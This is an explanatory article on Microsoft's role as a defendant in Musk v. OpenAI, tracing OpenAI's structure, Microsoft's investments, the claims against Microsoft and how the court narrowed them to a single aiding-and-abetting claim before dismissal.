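# Microsoft as a Defendant in Musk v. OpenAI and the Dismissal of the Claim Against It

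## OpenAI's charity, its for-profit arm and Microsoft's money

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, filed in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2024. He accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. In November 2024 he added Microsoft, which had by then agreed to invest about $13 billion in that business. When the trial opened in April 2026, the only remaining claim against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted a breach of duty by OpenAI, which means knowingly giving substantial help to the breach. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft, with no finding on what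 Microsoft had known or done.

The parties agree on most of the history behind the claim. The fullest account is in Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in January before the trial. (Summary judgment is a ruling that ends a claim early because no important fact is in real dispute.) She remarked that the parties might disagree about what the facts meant, but not about whether they existed.

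### The nonprofit and Musk's gifts

Altman, Brockman, Musk and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. They thought that someone other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can master most fields as well as human experts. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from backers that included Amazon's cloud business. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) counted only about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020.

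The founders wrote the company's purpose into its certificate of incorporation, and the lawsuit later relied on their wording. The certificate said that OpenAI would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, that the technology would benefit the public, and that the company was not organised for anyone's private gain. It also said OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning publish it for anyone to use and modify. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to remove the open-source phrase and say instead that it would seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit.

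Musk gave about $38 million. According to Gonzalez Rogers, that included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Musk had earlier claimed to have given more than $44 million in cash. The money reached OpenAI through intermediaries. At first Musk paid YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still advise where it should go. OpenAI argued that giving this way had ended Musk's legal connection to his gifts. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because Musk had advised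 the funds to give to OpenAI, they had done so, and nobody could identify a gift that had gone elsewhere.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost more than donors would give, and they began to argue about what should replace the pure charity and who should run it. On 20 September Musk told the others to do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would pay nothing more until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI had given him a conflict of interest. OpenAI's later, more critical account, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), says he left after his co-founders refused him full control and rejected a merger with Tesla, saying they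 had no chance of success unless they raised billions.

Musk kept paying the rent after he resigned. He gave just under $10 million after his resignation, about a quarter of his total contributions, and made the last payment on 14 September 2020, fourteen months after Microsoft became an investor.

### The capped-profit company

Microsoft could not buy a share of a charity, so it invested in OpenAI LP, a partnership that OpenAI had formed in Delaware in September 2018 under the name SummerSafe, L.P., according to Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). OpenAI (2019) announced it on 11 March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling that each negotiated in advance, and anything above the ceilings belonged to the nonprofit. The ceiling for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower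 multiples.

The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the partnership at once, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors also agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

OpenAI's representative testified that the cap stood "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only once profits had passed that mark. Musk called the cap illusory, while OpenAI had written in 2019 that success would bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The two positions are largely compatible. The charity would collect most of the money if AGI produced trillions of dollars, but it might collect nothing from this source even if OpenAI became one of the most profitable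 companies in history.

OpenAI then moved all its employees to the for-profit arm, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. In its public announcement, OpenAI had mentioned only "most of our staff". The nonprofit kept control of the partnership, its claim on profits above the cap, and some educational and policy programmes.

### What Musk alleged and what OpenAI answered

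A charitable trust is property given for a stated charitable purpose, and its holder must by law use it for that purpose. California courts look for a donor who showed that they intended to create a trust, property to put into it, and a charitable purpose. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally for another person or for a purpose, and a trustee owes one to the trust. Musk claimed that OpenAI held his gifts in trust and broke its fiduciary duty, and that Microsoft helped it do so.

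Musk said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. He alleged that Altman and Brockman kept him giving by assuring him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit while they planned something else, and then used the charity's assets to enrich themselves and their investors. In the *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), his lawyers called the result "a wealth machine for themselves, Microsoft, and Silicon Valley insiders". The complaint had gone further and described OpenAI as "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft". Musk did not object to every kind of for-profit arm. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the founders had discussed one, and compared it to the shop that supports a museum, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. On that view, the wrong was letting the for-profit arm take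 over the charity.

OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts did not create a trust because he gave them for the charity's general purposes, without restrictions. It added that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, and had left because he could not control it. Its best document is a set of notes from a call that September, in which Musk asks how to turn the nonprofit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a B-corp or C-corp, both forms of for-profit company. He adds that the nonprofit should continue to exist "in some form". According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI also attributed the suit to revenge by Musk, who now owned a competitor, xAI.

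Under the Restatement of Trusts, the standard summary of American trust law, a gift to an institution creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the institution's general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a specific purpose can be something the institution already does. She took the example of a donation to a hospital "to support medical research", which creates a trust even though research is part of what a research hospital is for. She saw no reason to treat differently a gift made on condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation stay that way. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had set such conditions.

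In private notes from November 2017, which became Musk's most quotable evidence, Brockman wrote that "It'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that claiming commitment to the nonprofit and then switching within three months would be "a lie". OpenAI replied that Brockman was weighing a commitment Musk had demanded, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave it. The notes are stronger evidence about how candid the founders were with Musk than about whether he had attached terms to his gifts, most of which he had already made by then.

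### Microsoft's support before it invested

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent OpenAI's founding announcement to his executives the day after it came out. Within a year, Microsoft was supplying OpenAI with discounted computing. OpenAI had been running its research on Amazon's cloud under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for a $10 million commitment and was due for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft offered $60 million of credits on Azure, its cloud service, for the same $10 million. In late August, Altman emailed Musk that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" spread over three years, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire.

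Musk objected to the conditions attached to the deal. One draft required OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, and he wrote that this made him "feel nauseous", according to GeekWire. Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the requirement. Microsoft ended up on the list of sponsors. The deal seems to have been a real subsidy. PC Gamer, citing Microsoft's emails, reported that OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for a graphics processor (the main type of chip used to train AI) against a list price of $1.15, and that Microsoft projected a loss of $15 million on the deal over three years.

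Microsoft was helping OpenAI well before 2019, but it was not yet an investor. The 2016 deal was with the charity, which Musk then co-chaired, and it gave Microsoft publicity and a customer but no share in any profits. Microsoft became an investor, with a share in any profits, once OpenAI had a for-profit company.

### The investments

The table's entries up to 2024 come from Gonzalez Rogers, except the price of the 2016 deal, which comes from GeekWire. The last row comes from the partnership agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025.

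| Date | What Microsoft put in | Where it went | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $60 million of computing credits for $10 million | OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Recognition as a sponsor |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | OpenAI LP | A convertible partnership interest, with rights to profits of up to $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | OpenAI LP | Rights to redeem up to $12 billion |
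| January 2023 | $10 billion | OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors | Rights to redeem up to $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary | A further investment in the subsidiary |
| October 2025 | Its existing investments, in a restructuring | OpenAI Group PBC, the successor company | A stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion |

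Under the capped-profit design, Microsoft could make up to 20 times its money on the 2019 investment and six times on each of the next two, so the multiples fell, as OpenAI had said they would. The three ceilings add up to $92 billion, which also appears as a target return in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The 20% annual increase, compounded, would double the $60 billion ceiling in about four years, so the cap limits an investor much less than a fixed one would.

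At trial, Nadella defended Microsoft's returns as the reward for taking a risk. He testified that Microsoft, which answers to shareholders, had negotiated the best deal it could and might have lost the $10 billion it invested in 2023. Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting his testimony, listed three ways money came back to Microsoft: OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of profits, and the return on its equity. The Azure payments did not depend on OpenAI making a profit.

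### The collaboration agreement

Alongside its first investment, Microsoft signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement ("JDCA" in the court papers) covering computing and technology. The nonprofit and OpenAI LP each signed it, so both the charity and its commercial arm took on obligations to Microsoft.

Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became the exclusive cloud computing supplier to both OpenAI entities. In return, it received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of their models for a year, during which the model could not be open source.

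The companies described the deal more mildly in public. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would become OpenAI's "preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies", and OpenAI (2019) used almost the same phrase, explaining that it would rather license some of its technology than become a product company. Both described the computing arrangement as exclusive, but neither mentioned an exclusive licence or a year in which OpenAI could not release a model openly. Those terms were the hardest to reconcile with the 2015 certificate.

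Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement with each of the next two large investments. In 2021 Microsoft promised more supercomputing capacity and gained wider rights to commercialise the resulting technology, and in 2023 they expanded both the capacity and the rights again. In each version OpenAI assured Microsoft that the deal would not breach any obligation OpenAI owed to a third party. Microsoft later cited those assurances when it denied knowing of any duty to Musk.

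### The October 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Such a company can make unlimited profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. Its investors now hold ordinary stock, and Microsoft's returns are no longer capped, as GeekWire noted during the trial. Microsoft's stake was roughly 27%, and would have been 32.5% without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The stake was worth $135 billion, about ten times the $13.75 billion in the table.

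Microsoft also kept much of what the collaboration agreement had given it. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. OpenAI still had to offer its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, exclusively on Azure until an independent panel of experts confirmed that it had reached AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and allowed OpenAI to release the weights of some models so that anyone could download and run them. The companies loosened the arrangement further in 2026.

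The original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control". On paper it does, because the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Until then, Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does.

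## How Microsoft was brought into the suit and its claims cut to one

Musk sued twice over OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft before he sued Microsoft. He brought the first case against OpenAI and Altman on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He claimed that OpenAI's close relationship with Microsoft had undermined OpenAI's mission of creating open-source technology, Rai (2024) reported for Bloomberg. He also asked the court to decide whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, might count as AGI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024). A ruling that it did could have hurt Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology did not then extend to AGI. Musk withdrew the case without explanation in June, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it, Fortune (2024) reported.

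Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court, with fifteen claims, up from five in the state suit, according to Law360's *Elon Musk Takes 2nd Swing At Suing OpenAI Founders* (2024). The first claims in the *Complaint* (2024) were for fraud and racketeering, including one for aiding and abetting fraud. The *Complaint* described Microsoft as OpenAI's partner in building "an opaque web of for-profit OpenAI affiliates" but still did not name it as a defendant. The defendants were Altman, Brockman and a long list of OpenAI companies and investment funds.

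### The amendment of November 2024

On 14 November 2024 Musk filed the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) ("verified" means that he swore to its contents). According to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024), it made 26 claims in 107 pages, up from 15 claims in 83 pages. Musk's AI company, xAI, joined him as a plaintiff, as did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who also worked for Musk.

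Musk added Microsoft as a defendant, along with two people who had linked it to OpenAI's board. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director since 2017, had also sat on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, because one claim could not go ahead without him and he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

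Musk's lawyers gave three reasons for amending the complaint. First, they said OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, which the August complaint had only anticipated, was now under way, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had hired investment banks to negotiate the size of Microsoft's stake. Second, they alleged that the two companies were trying to deprive competitors such as xAI of money by getting investors to promise not to fund them. Third, they said OpenAI's safety practices had deteriorated.

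The new allegation about investors turned Microsoft from a partner into an alleged conspirator against xAI. According to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk adds Microsoft to suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2024), Altman imposed the condition "in concert with and at the urging of other Defendants" during a funding round in October 2024. Musk's side alleged this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something but do not yet have direct knowledge of it.

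Musk probably also had a practical reason for adding Microsoft. He wanted the court to void any contract with a defendant that conflicted with the charity's purposes, and courts are reluctant to cancel a company's contracts when the company is not a party to the case.

In October, before the amendment, OpenAI called the federal suit part of a campaign to harass it for Musk's "own competitive advantage". After the amendment, an OpenAI spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new version was Musk's "third attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims", according to Xataka On. In late January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI filed separate motions to dismiss, which called the allegations "conclusory", Law360 reported.

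OpenAI's argument that competition motivated the suit had some merit. Musk, a disappointed donor, was the only plaintiff until November, when he was joined by xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. More than half of the claims against Microsoft then concerned competition in the AI market. But OpenAI's planned conversion also gave Musk a reason to act that was unrelated to xAI.

### Sixteen claims

Sixteen of the 26 claims were against Microsoft. In the table, the numbers come from the November 2024 complaint, and "phase two" is the part of the case the court later put off. The federal antitrust laws involved are the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act. The Cartwright Act is California's equivalent.

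| No. | Claim | What Musk alleged against Microsoft | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Unjust enrichment | It kept benefits derived from his gifts and the charity's assets | Judgment for Microsoft, January 2026 |
| V | Interference with contract | It used its power as funder and computing supplier to make OpenAI break its agreement with him | Judgment for Microsoft, January 2026 |
| VIII | Aiding and abetting fraud | It knew that Altman and Brockman were deceiving him, and helped | Dismissal, May 2025 |
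| IX | Sherman Act, section 1 | It agreed with OpenAI to restrain trade, including by keeping investors from rivals | Phase two |
| X | Sherman Act, section 2 | It monopolised generative AI with OpenAI, or tried to; together they held nearly 70% of the market | Phase two |
| XI | Cartwright Act, section 16720 | It combined with OpenAI to limit competition and settle prices | Phase two |
| XII | Unfair Practices Act (California) | It sold computing and AI below cost to injure competitors, and gave OpenAI secret discounts | Phase two |
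| XIII | Clayton Act, section 3 | It supplied computing on condition that OpenAI not use a competitor's | Phase two |
| XIV | Cartwright Act, section 16727 | The same exclusive dealing, under state law | Phase two |
| XV | Clayton Act, section 7 | It acquired stock and assets of OpenAI in a way that might reduce competition | Phase two |
| XVI | Clayton Act, section 8 | It shared board members with a competitor | Dismissal, March 2025 |
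| XVII | Unfair competition (California) | It took part in unlawful business practices, including an unapproved merger in all but name | Phase two |
| XXI | Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty to Musk | It knew of the duties OpenAI, Altman and Brockman owed him, and helped break them | Trial, April 2026 |
| XXIV | Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI, Inc. | It helped Altman and Brockman break their duties as directors of the charity | Dismissal, May 2025 |
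| XXV | Racketeering | It helped run OpenAI through repeated fraud by email and bank wire | Dismissal with permission to amend, May 2025; gone by January 2026 |
| XXVI | Racketeering conspiracy | It agreed to take part in that scheme | The same |

Many of these claims rested on the idea that the two companies had become one. "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft", the complaint says. Its main evidence came from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him four days later. Musk alleged that Microsoft had used OpenAI's dependence on its computing power to force the board to take Altman back, helped choose the new directors, and gained the observer seat. He quoted Nadella's remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

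The aiding and abetting claims depended on Microsoft having known of a wrong. In November 2024 Musk had little direct evidence of that. His lawyers inferred it from Hoffman's seats on both boards and from the checks any company would make before investing $13.75 billion, which they thought must have included reading OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. They also alleged, again on information and belief, that Microsoft knew of Musk's donations and the conditions attached to them.

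### The refused injunction

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the conversion and several other things while the case went on. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that he will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public. Two of Musk's four requests directly concerned Microsoft, one about the alleged promises not to fund competitors and the other about shared board members.

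Federal antitrust enforcers gave Musk some support. They told the court that a boycott claim could be valid even if the agreement was "vertical", meaning between firms at different levels of a market, and that the court could consider whether the board links had let competitors exchange confidential information, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. These arguments concerned how to read the law, but Musk's difficulty was evidence. At the February 2025 hearing, Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly asked his lawyer for evidence that Microsoft had made an anticompetitive deal with OpenAI, and she ordered Altman to address the alleged promises under oath, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

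The judge refused all four requests on 4 March, giving her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). xAI had relied on three newspaper articles as evidence of the alleged boycott, and they mentioned Microsoft only in passing. It had no statement from any investor who had promised not to invest in OpenAI's competitors. The judge disregarded further declarations because xAI had filed them too late. Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI and close business relationship with it did not prove that the two had agreed to shut out competitors. Altman swore that OpenAI had never made staying away from competitors a condition of investment, but that certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they took an active stake in a competitor. There was also little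 sign of irreparable harm, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion.

The claim about shared board members was the first of the sixteen that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board about a year and a half before Musk asked for the injunction, and Templeton had left four months before. Musk's lawyers cited cases in which a defendant could not escape a suit by stopping the conduct. Gonzalez Rogers answered that this rule applies to suits that were valid when filed, and here the overlap had ended before Musk first complained of it.

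The judge found the charity claim closer. She called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's emails had created a charitable trust or a contract, which was too weak a basis for an injunction. But she agreed that the public would suffer irreparable harm if a charity used tax-subsidised money to turn itself into a business. So she offered a quick trial on that claim, and perhaps on the related contract claims, in the autumn of 2025 if the parties put everything else on hold. She thought the whole case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

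### Two phases

On 4 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers divided the case into phases. The sides had proposed different lists of claims for the early trial, and she adopted OpenAI's. Phase one covered the claims about Musk's gifts and what OpenAI had done with them, while the antitrust claims and related ones were left for phase two. By May the first trial had moved to 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft*.

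The division put half of the original sixteen claims against Microsoft into phase two, where they were still pending when the first trial began. The claims that moved ahead treated Microsoft as an accessory to what OpenAI had done to its own charity.

### The motions to dismiss

In a motion to dismiss, a defendant argues that a claim would fail even if every fact in the complaint were true (Piedmont Exedra, *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*). Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the phase one claims on 1 May 2025 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*.

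The claim that Microsoft aided and abetted fraud failed because a company cannot help someone make a false promise after it has been made. The false promises Musk described ran from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing that could have helped OpenAI become a for-profit until July 2019. Even if Microsoft later learned of the promises while checking its investment, that would not show it knew they had been dishonest.

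The claim that Microsoft had helped Altman and Brockman break their duties to the charity failed because Musk and Zilis were suing on OpenAI's behalf, and neither was still a member with the right to do that. The racketeering claims failed because setting up subsidiaries and developing technology are not crimes of the kind the racketeering law covers. The judge allowed Musk to try those again, and three weeks later he included two racketeering claims in the *Second Amended Complaint*, but neither was among the claims remaining the following January.

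That left three claims against Microsoft. Musk had plausibly alleged that he had an unwritten contract with OpenAI, implied by the parties' conduct, and that Microsoft had interfered with it. He had also plausibly alleged that Microsoft knew of the charitable trust and gave substantial help in violating it. The third claim, unjust enrichment, survived because it rested on the same conduct as the other two.

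Timing did not defeat this aiding and abetting claim, although it had defeated the fraud one. A breach of trust depends on what the trustee does with the property after the promise on which a fraud claim would rest, and much of what Musk complained about happened after July 2019.

The judge narrowed the claim in two ways. Under California law, a helper is liable for aiding and abetting if it knows that the other person is breaching a duty and gives substantial help, or if it helps and also breaches its own duty to the victim. Microsoft owed Musk no duty, so Musk had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach. The judge also dropped OpenAI's for-profit companies from the claim, because Musk had described them as extensions of OpenAI and under California law an agent cannot aid and abet itself. This left Microsoft as the only defendant accused of aiding a breach.

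OpenAI had countersued Musk, accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign" that included "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", and Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August. The counterclaims joined the antitrust claims in phase two, and Microsoft's position did not change.

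### What summary judgment tests

By winter both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, and Microsoft asked for summary judgment on the three remaining phase one claims against it. On such a motion, the court examines the evidence to see whether any important fact is really in dispute, whereas a motion to dismiss tests the allegations themselves.

At summary judgment, the judge reads all the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion, here Musk, and draws reasonable inferences in his favour. She does not decide whose evidence is better. The other side can still win by showing that Musk has no evidence on a point he would have to prove at trial. A plaintiff who survives summary judgment has therefore shown only that there is something for a trial to decide.

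At the hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers for Musk and OpenAI that "This case is going to trial." *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial* (Swift, 2026) reported that Microsoft "fared much better". On 15 January, Gonzalez Rogers issued her written decision, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which sent the claims against OpenAI to trial and disposed of two of the three claims against Microsoft.

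### Why interference with contract fell

To win on interference, Musk had to show a valid contract between himself and someone other than Microsoft. In May 2025 the judge rejected his claim of an express contract, because emails exchanged over several years did not amount to one, but she let the implied contract claim stand. She later required him to choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, and on 9 October he chose unjust enrichment. It may have suited him better against OpenAI, because it focuses on what a defendant gained, whereas contract damages usually measure what the plaintiff lost.

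The choice also removed the contract that Microsoft had allegedly interfered with. Microsoft made this point in a footnote to its motion, and Musk's lawyers conceded it at the hearing. The court never decided whether Microsoft had pushed OpenAI into breaking a promise to Musk.

### Why unjust enrichment fell

When a plaintiff brings unjust enrichment as a standalone claim in California, the court treats a defendant who unfairly received a benefit from the plaintiff as if the defendant had agreed by contract to return it. The plaintiff must show that such a benefit passed from him to the defendant. Musk had donated to OpenAI but had given Microsoft nothing, and whatever Microsoft gained came from its own investments in OpenAI's business. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had neither alleged nor cited any evidence that Microsoft "obtained any benefit directly" from him.

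The unjust enrichment claim also duplicated the aiding and abetting claim. Musk's lawyers conceded at the hearing that the two relied on the same evidence and sought the same relief. California courts usually dismiss such a duplicate but let the plaintiff seek the same recovery as a remedy if he proves the other claim, and the judge did so here. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026), a summary on a blog run mostly by law professors, also notes this qualification.

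Microsoft had one fewer claim to defend, but Musk could still ask the court to take Microsoft's gains from the partnership if he proved that the company had aided and abetted a breach.

### The claim that went to trial

The judge refused summary judgment on the aiding and abetting claim because she found enough evidence to leave open whether Microsoft knew of a breach. That claim was now the only one against Microsoft in phase one.

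The claim against Microsoft was described as aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty in the complaints and the January order, and as aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust at trial. Both names describe the same accusation. Musk said that his donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman owed him a fiduciary duty because of it, and that they breached that duty by breaking the trust's terms. Gonzalez Rogers had used both descriptions since May 2025, when she wrote under the heading of fiduciary duty that Microsoft allegedly "knew of the charitable trust".

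The name used at trial fits the later stage of the case better. In May 2025 the judge accepted that a fiduciary relationship might rest on "a contract or charitable trust". Musk stopped relying on a contract that October, and in January the judge described OpenAI's duty to him as arising under the trust. From then on, the claim against Microsoft depended on Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

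## Whether Microsoft knew of a breach of trust

To win the claim that went to trial, Musk had to prove that people at Microsoft knew of a breach of trust and that the company gave substantial help or encouragement to it. *Casey v. U.S. Bank National Ass'n* (Ikola, 2005), a California Court of Appeal decision, set out this rule, which Gonzalez Rogers applied. In its motion for summary judgment, Microsoft argued only that it lacked the required knowledge.

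### What counts as knowledge

*Casey* shows how strict the requirement is. Officers of an investment company, DFJ Italia, had allegedly taken more than $36 million from it, and its bankruptcy trustee sued three banks for helping them. He alleged that the banks had let the officers open accounts with invalid tax numbers, paid obviously forged cheques, and allowed some $6 million in cash to leave their vaults in unmarked duffel bags. He also alleged that they knew the officers were laundering money. Ikola assumed all of this was true and still found the complaint inadequate, because the trustee had not alleged that the banks knew the money belonged to DFJ. On the alleged facts, they knew that "something fishy was going on", but a defendant must know of the specific wrong it is accused of helping. The court gave the trustee a chance to amend his complaint.

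Ikola's method was to identify the breach exactly and then ask whether the defendant knew about that breach. He took it from a New York bankruptcy case about a company called Sharp. Sharp's lender had allegedly found out that the company was inflating its receivables (the money its customers owed it), but the lawsuit was about the diversion of $44 million to businesses that Sharp's principals owned or controlled. The court held that "suspicion and surmise do not constitute actual knowledge". Ikola contrasted the case with *Neilson v. Union Bank*, where investors alleged that four banks knew a customer was running a Ponzi scheme and had departed from their usual procedures to accommodate him. Those allegations were enough for the case to continue.

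Suppose a charity runs a free clinic in a building that a donor gave it on the written condition that it never charge patients. The charity then borrows money to turn the clinic into a private practice. The loan officer might suspect that the donor would be unhappy about this. She might also have failed to ask for the deed of gift when a careful lender would have, in which case she should have known about the condition. Neither is enough to make the lender liable for aiding the breach. The lender can be liable only if she has actual knowledge, which requires her to know about the condition and to know that the charity is going to break it.

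The donor can prove that the loan officer knew the terms of the deed without a confession. If the deed is in her file with her notes in the margin, a jury can conclude that she must have known what was in it. Gonzalez Rogers accepted this kind of inference from circumstantial evidence as a way to prove actual knowledge. It is not enough that the officer should have known, meaning that she would have found out if she had been more careful. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected that standard in *Paskenta v. Umpqua Bank* (published by FindLaw). Paskenta had alleged that irregularities in its accounts required the bank to investigate further, and the court held that this was not an allegation of actual knowledge.

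Ikola was strict with banks partly because a loose test for aiding and abetting would have undermined California policy. To protect privacy and keep payments moving, the state does not generally require banks to police their customers' accounts. A company that negotiates a billion-dollar investment, as Microsoft did, learns much more about its partner than a bank learns about an account holder, so a jury could more easily infer that it knew what its partner was doing. But the claim still required actual knowledge, a requirement Ikola traced to a 1908 California Supreme Court decision about a fraudulent land sale.

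Microsoft also argued that it could not have intended to help a breach because it did not know of any duty to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers answered that aiding and abetting has no separate intent requirement, and that a helper only has to intend the actions that help. Older cases are less clear on this, and *Casey* itself quotes a 1988 decision under which the defendant "must have knowledge and intent", but she read the discussion of intent in *Casey* as part of its discussion of knowledge. Under her reading, if the lender in the example knows about the condition, it makes no difference that she only wants the interest. Likewise, Musk did not have to prove that Microsoft wanted to harm the charity, and it would be no defense for Microsoft that it only wanted a good return.

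### The evidence before trial

In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had identified "considerable evidence" that Microsoft's knowledge went beyond a vague suspicion. That evidence includes an email by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture that would sell hardware and related services for training AI. Nadella circulated the plans internally, and Scott replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He wrote that he could not imagine, "ideologically", that they had funded an open effort to bring machine-learning talent together so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

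Sixteen months before Microsoft invested, Scott had noticed the same conflict that Musk later sued over. But he raised it as a question and called the problem ideological. He was also reacting to a plan for a hardware business, a year before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company that Microsoft invested in. The email is strong evidence that a senior executive thought the donors might object, but weaker evidence that he knew they had a legal right to.

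The next document is notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020, a month after Musk publicly criticised Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model. According to the notes, the executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The phrase has no object, but Gonzalez Rogers presumed it meant OpenAI. Nadella commented that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

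By then Microsoft's chief executive knew that Musk objected to OpenAI becoming closed, and he took the objection seriously enough to raise it with colleagues. The notes are too fragmentary to show what worried them. Their fear of getting "caught up in something" may have been about a lawsuit, or only about being drawn into a public quarrel with Musk.

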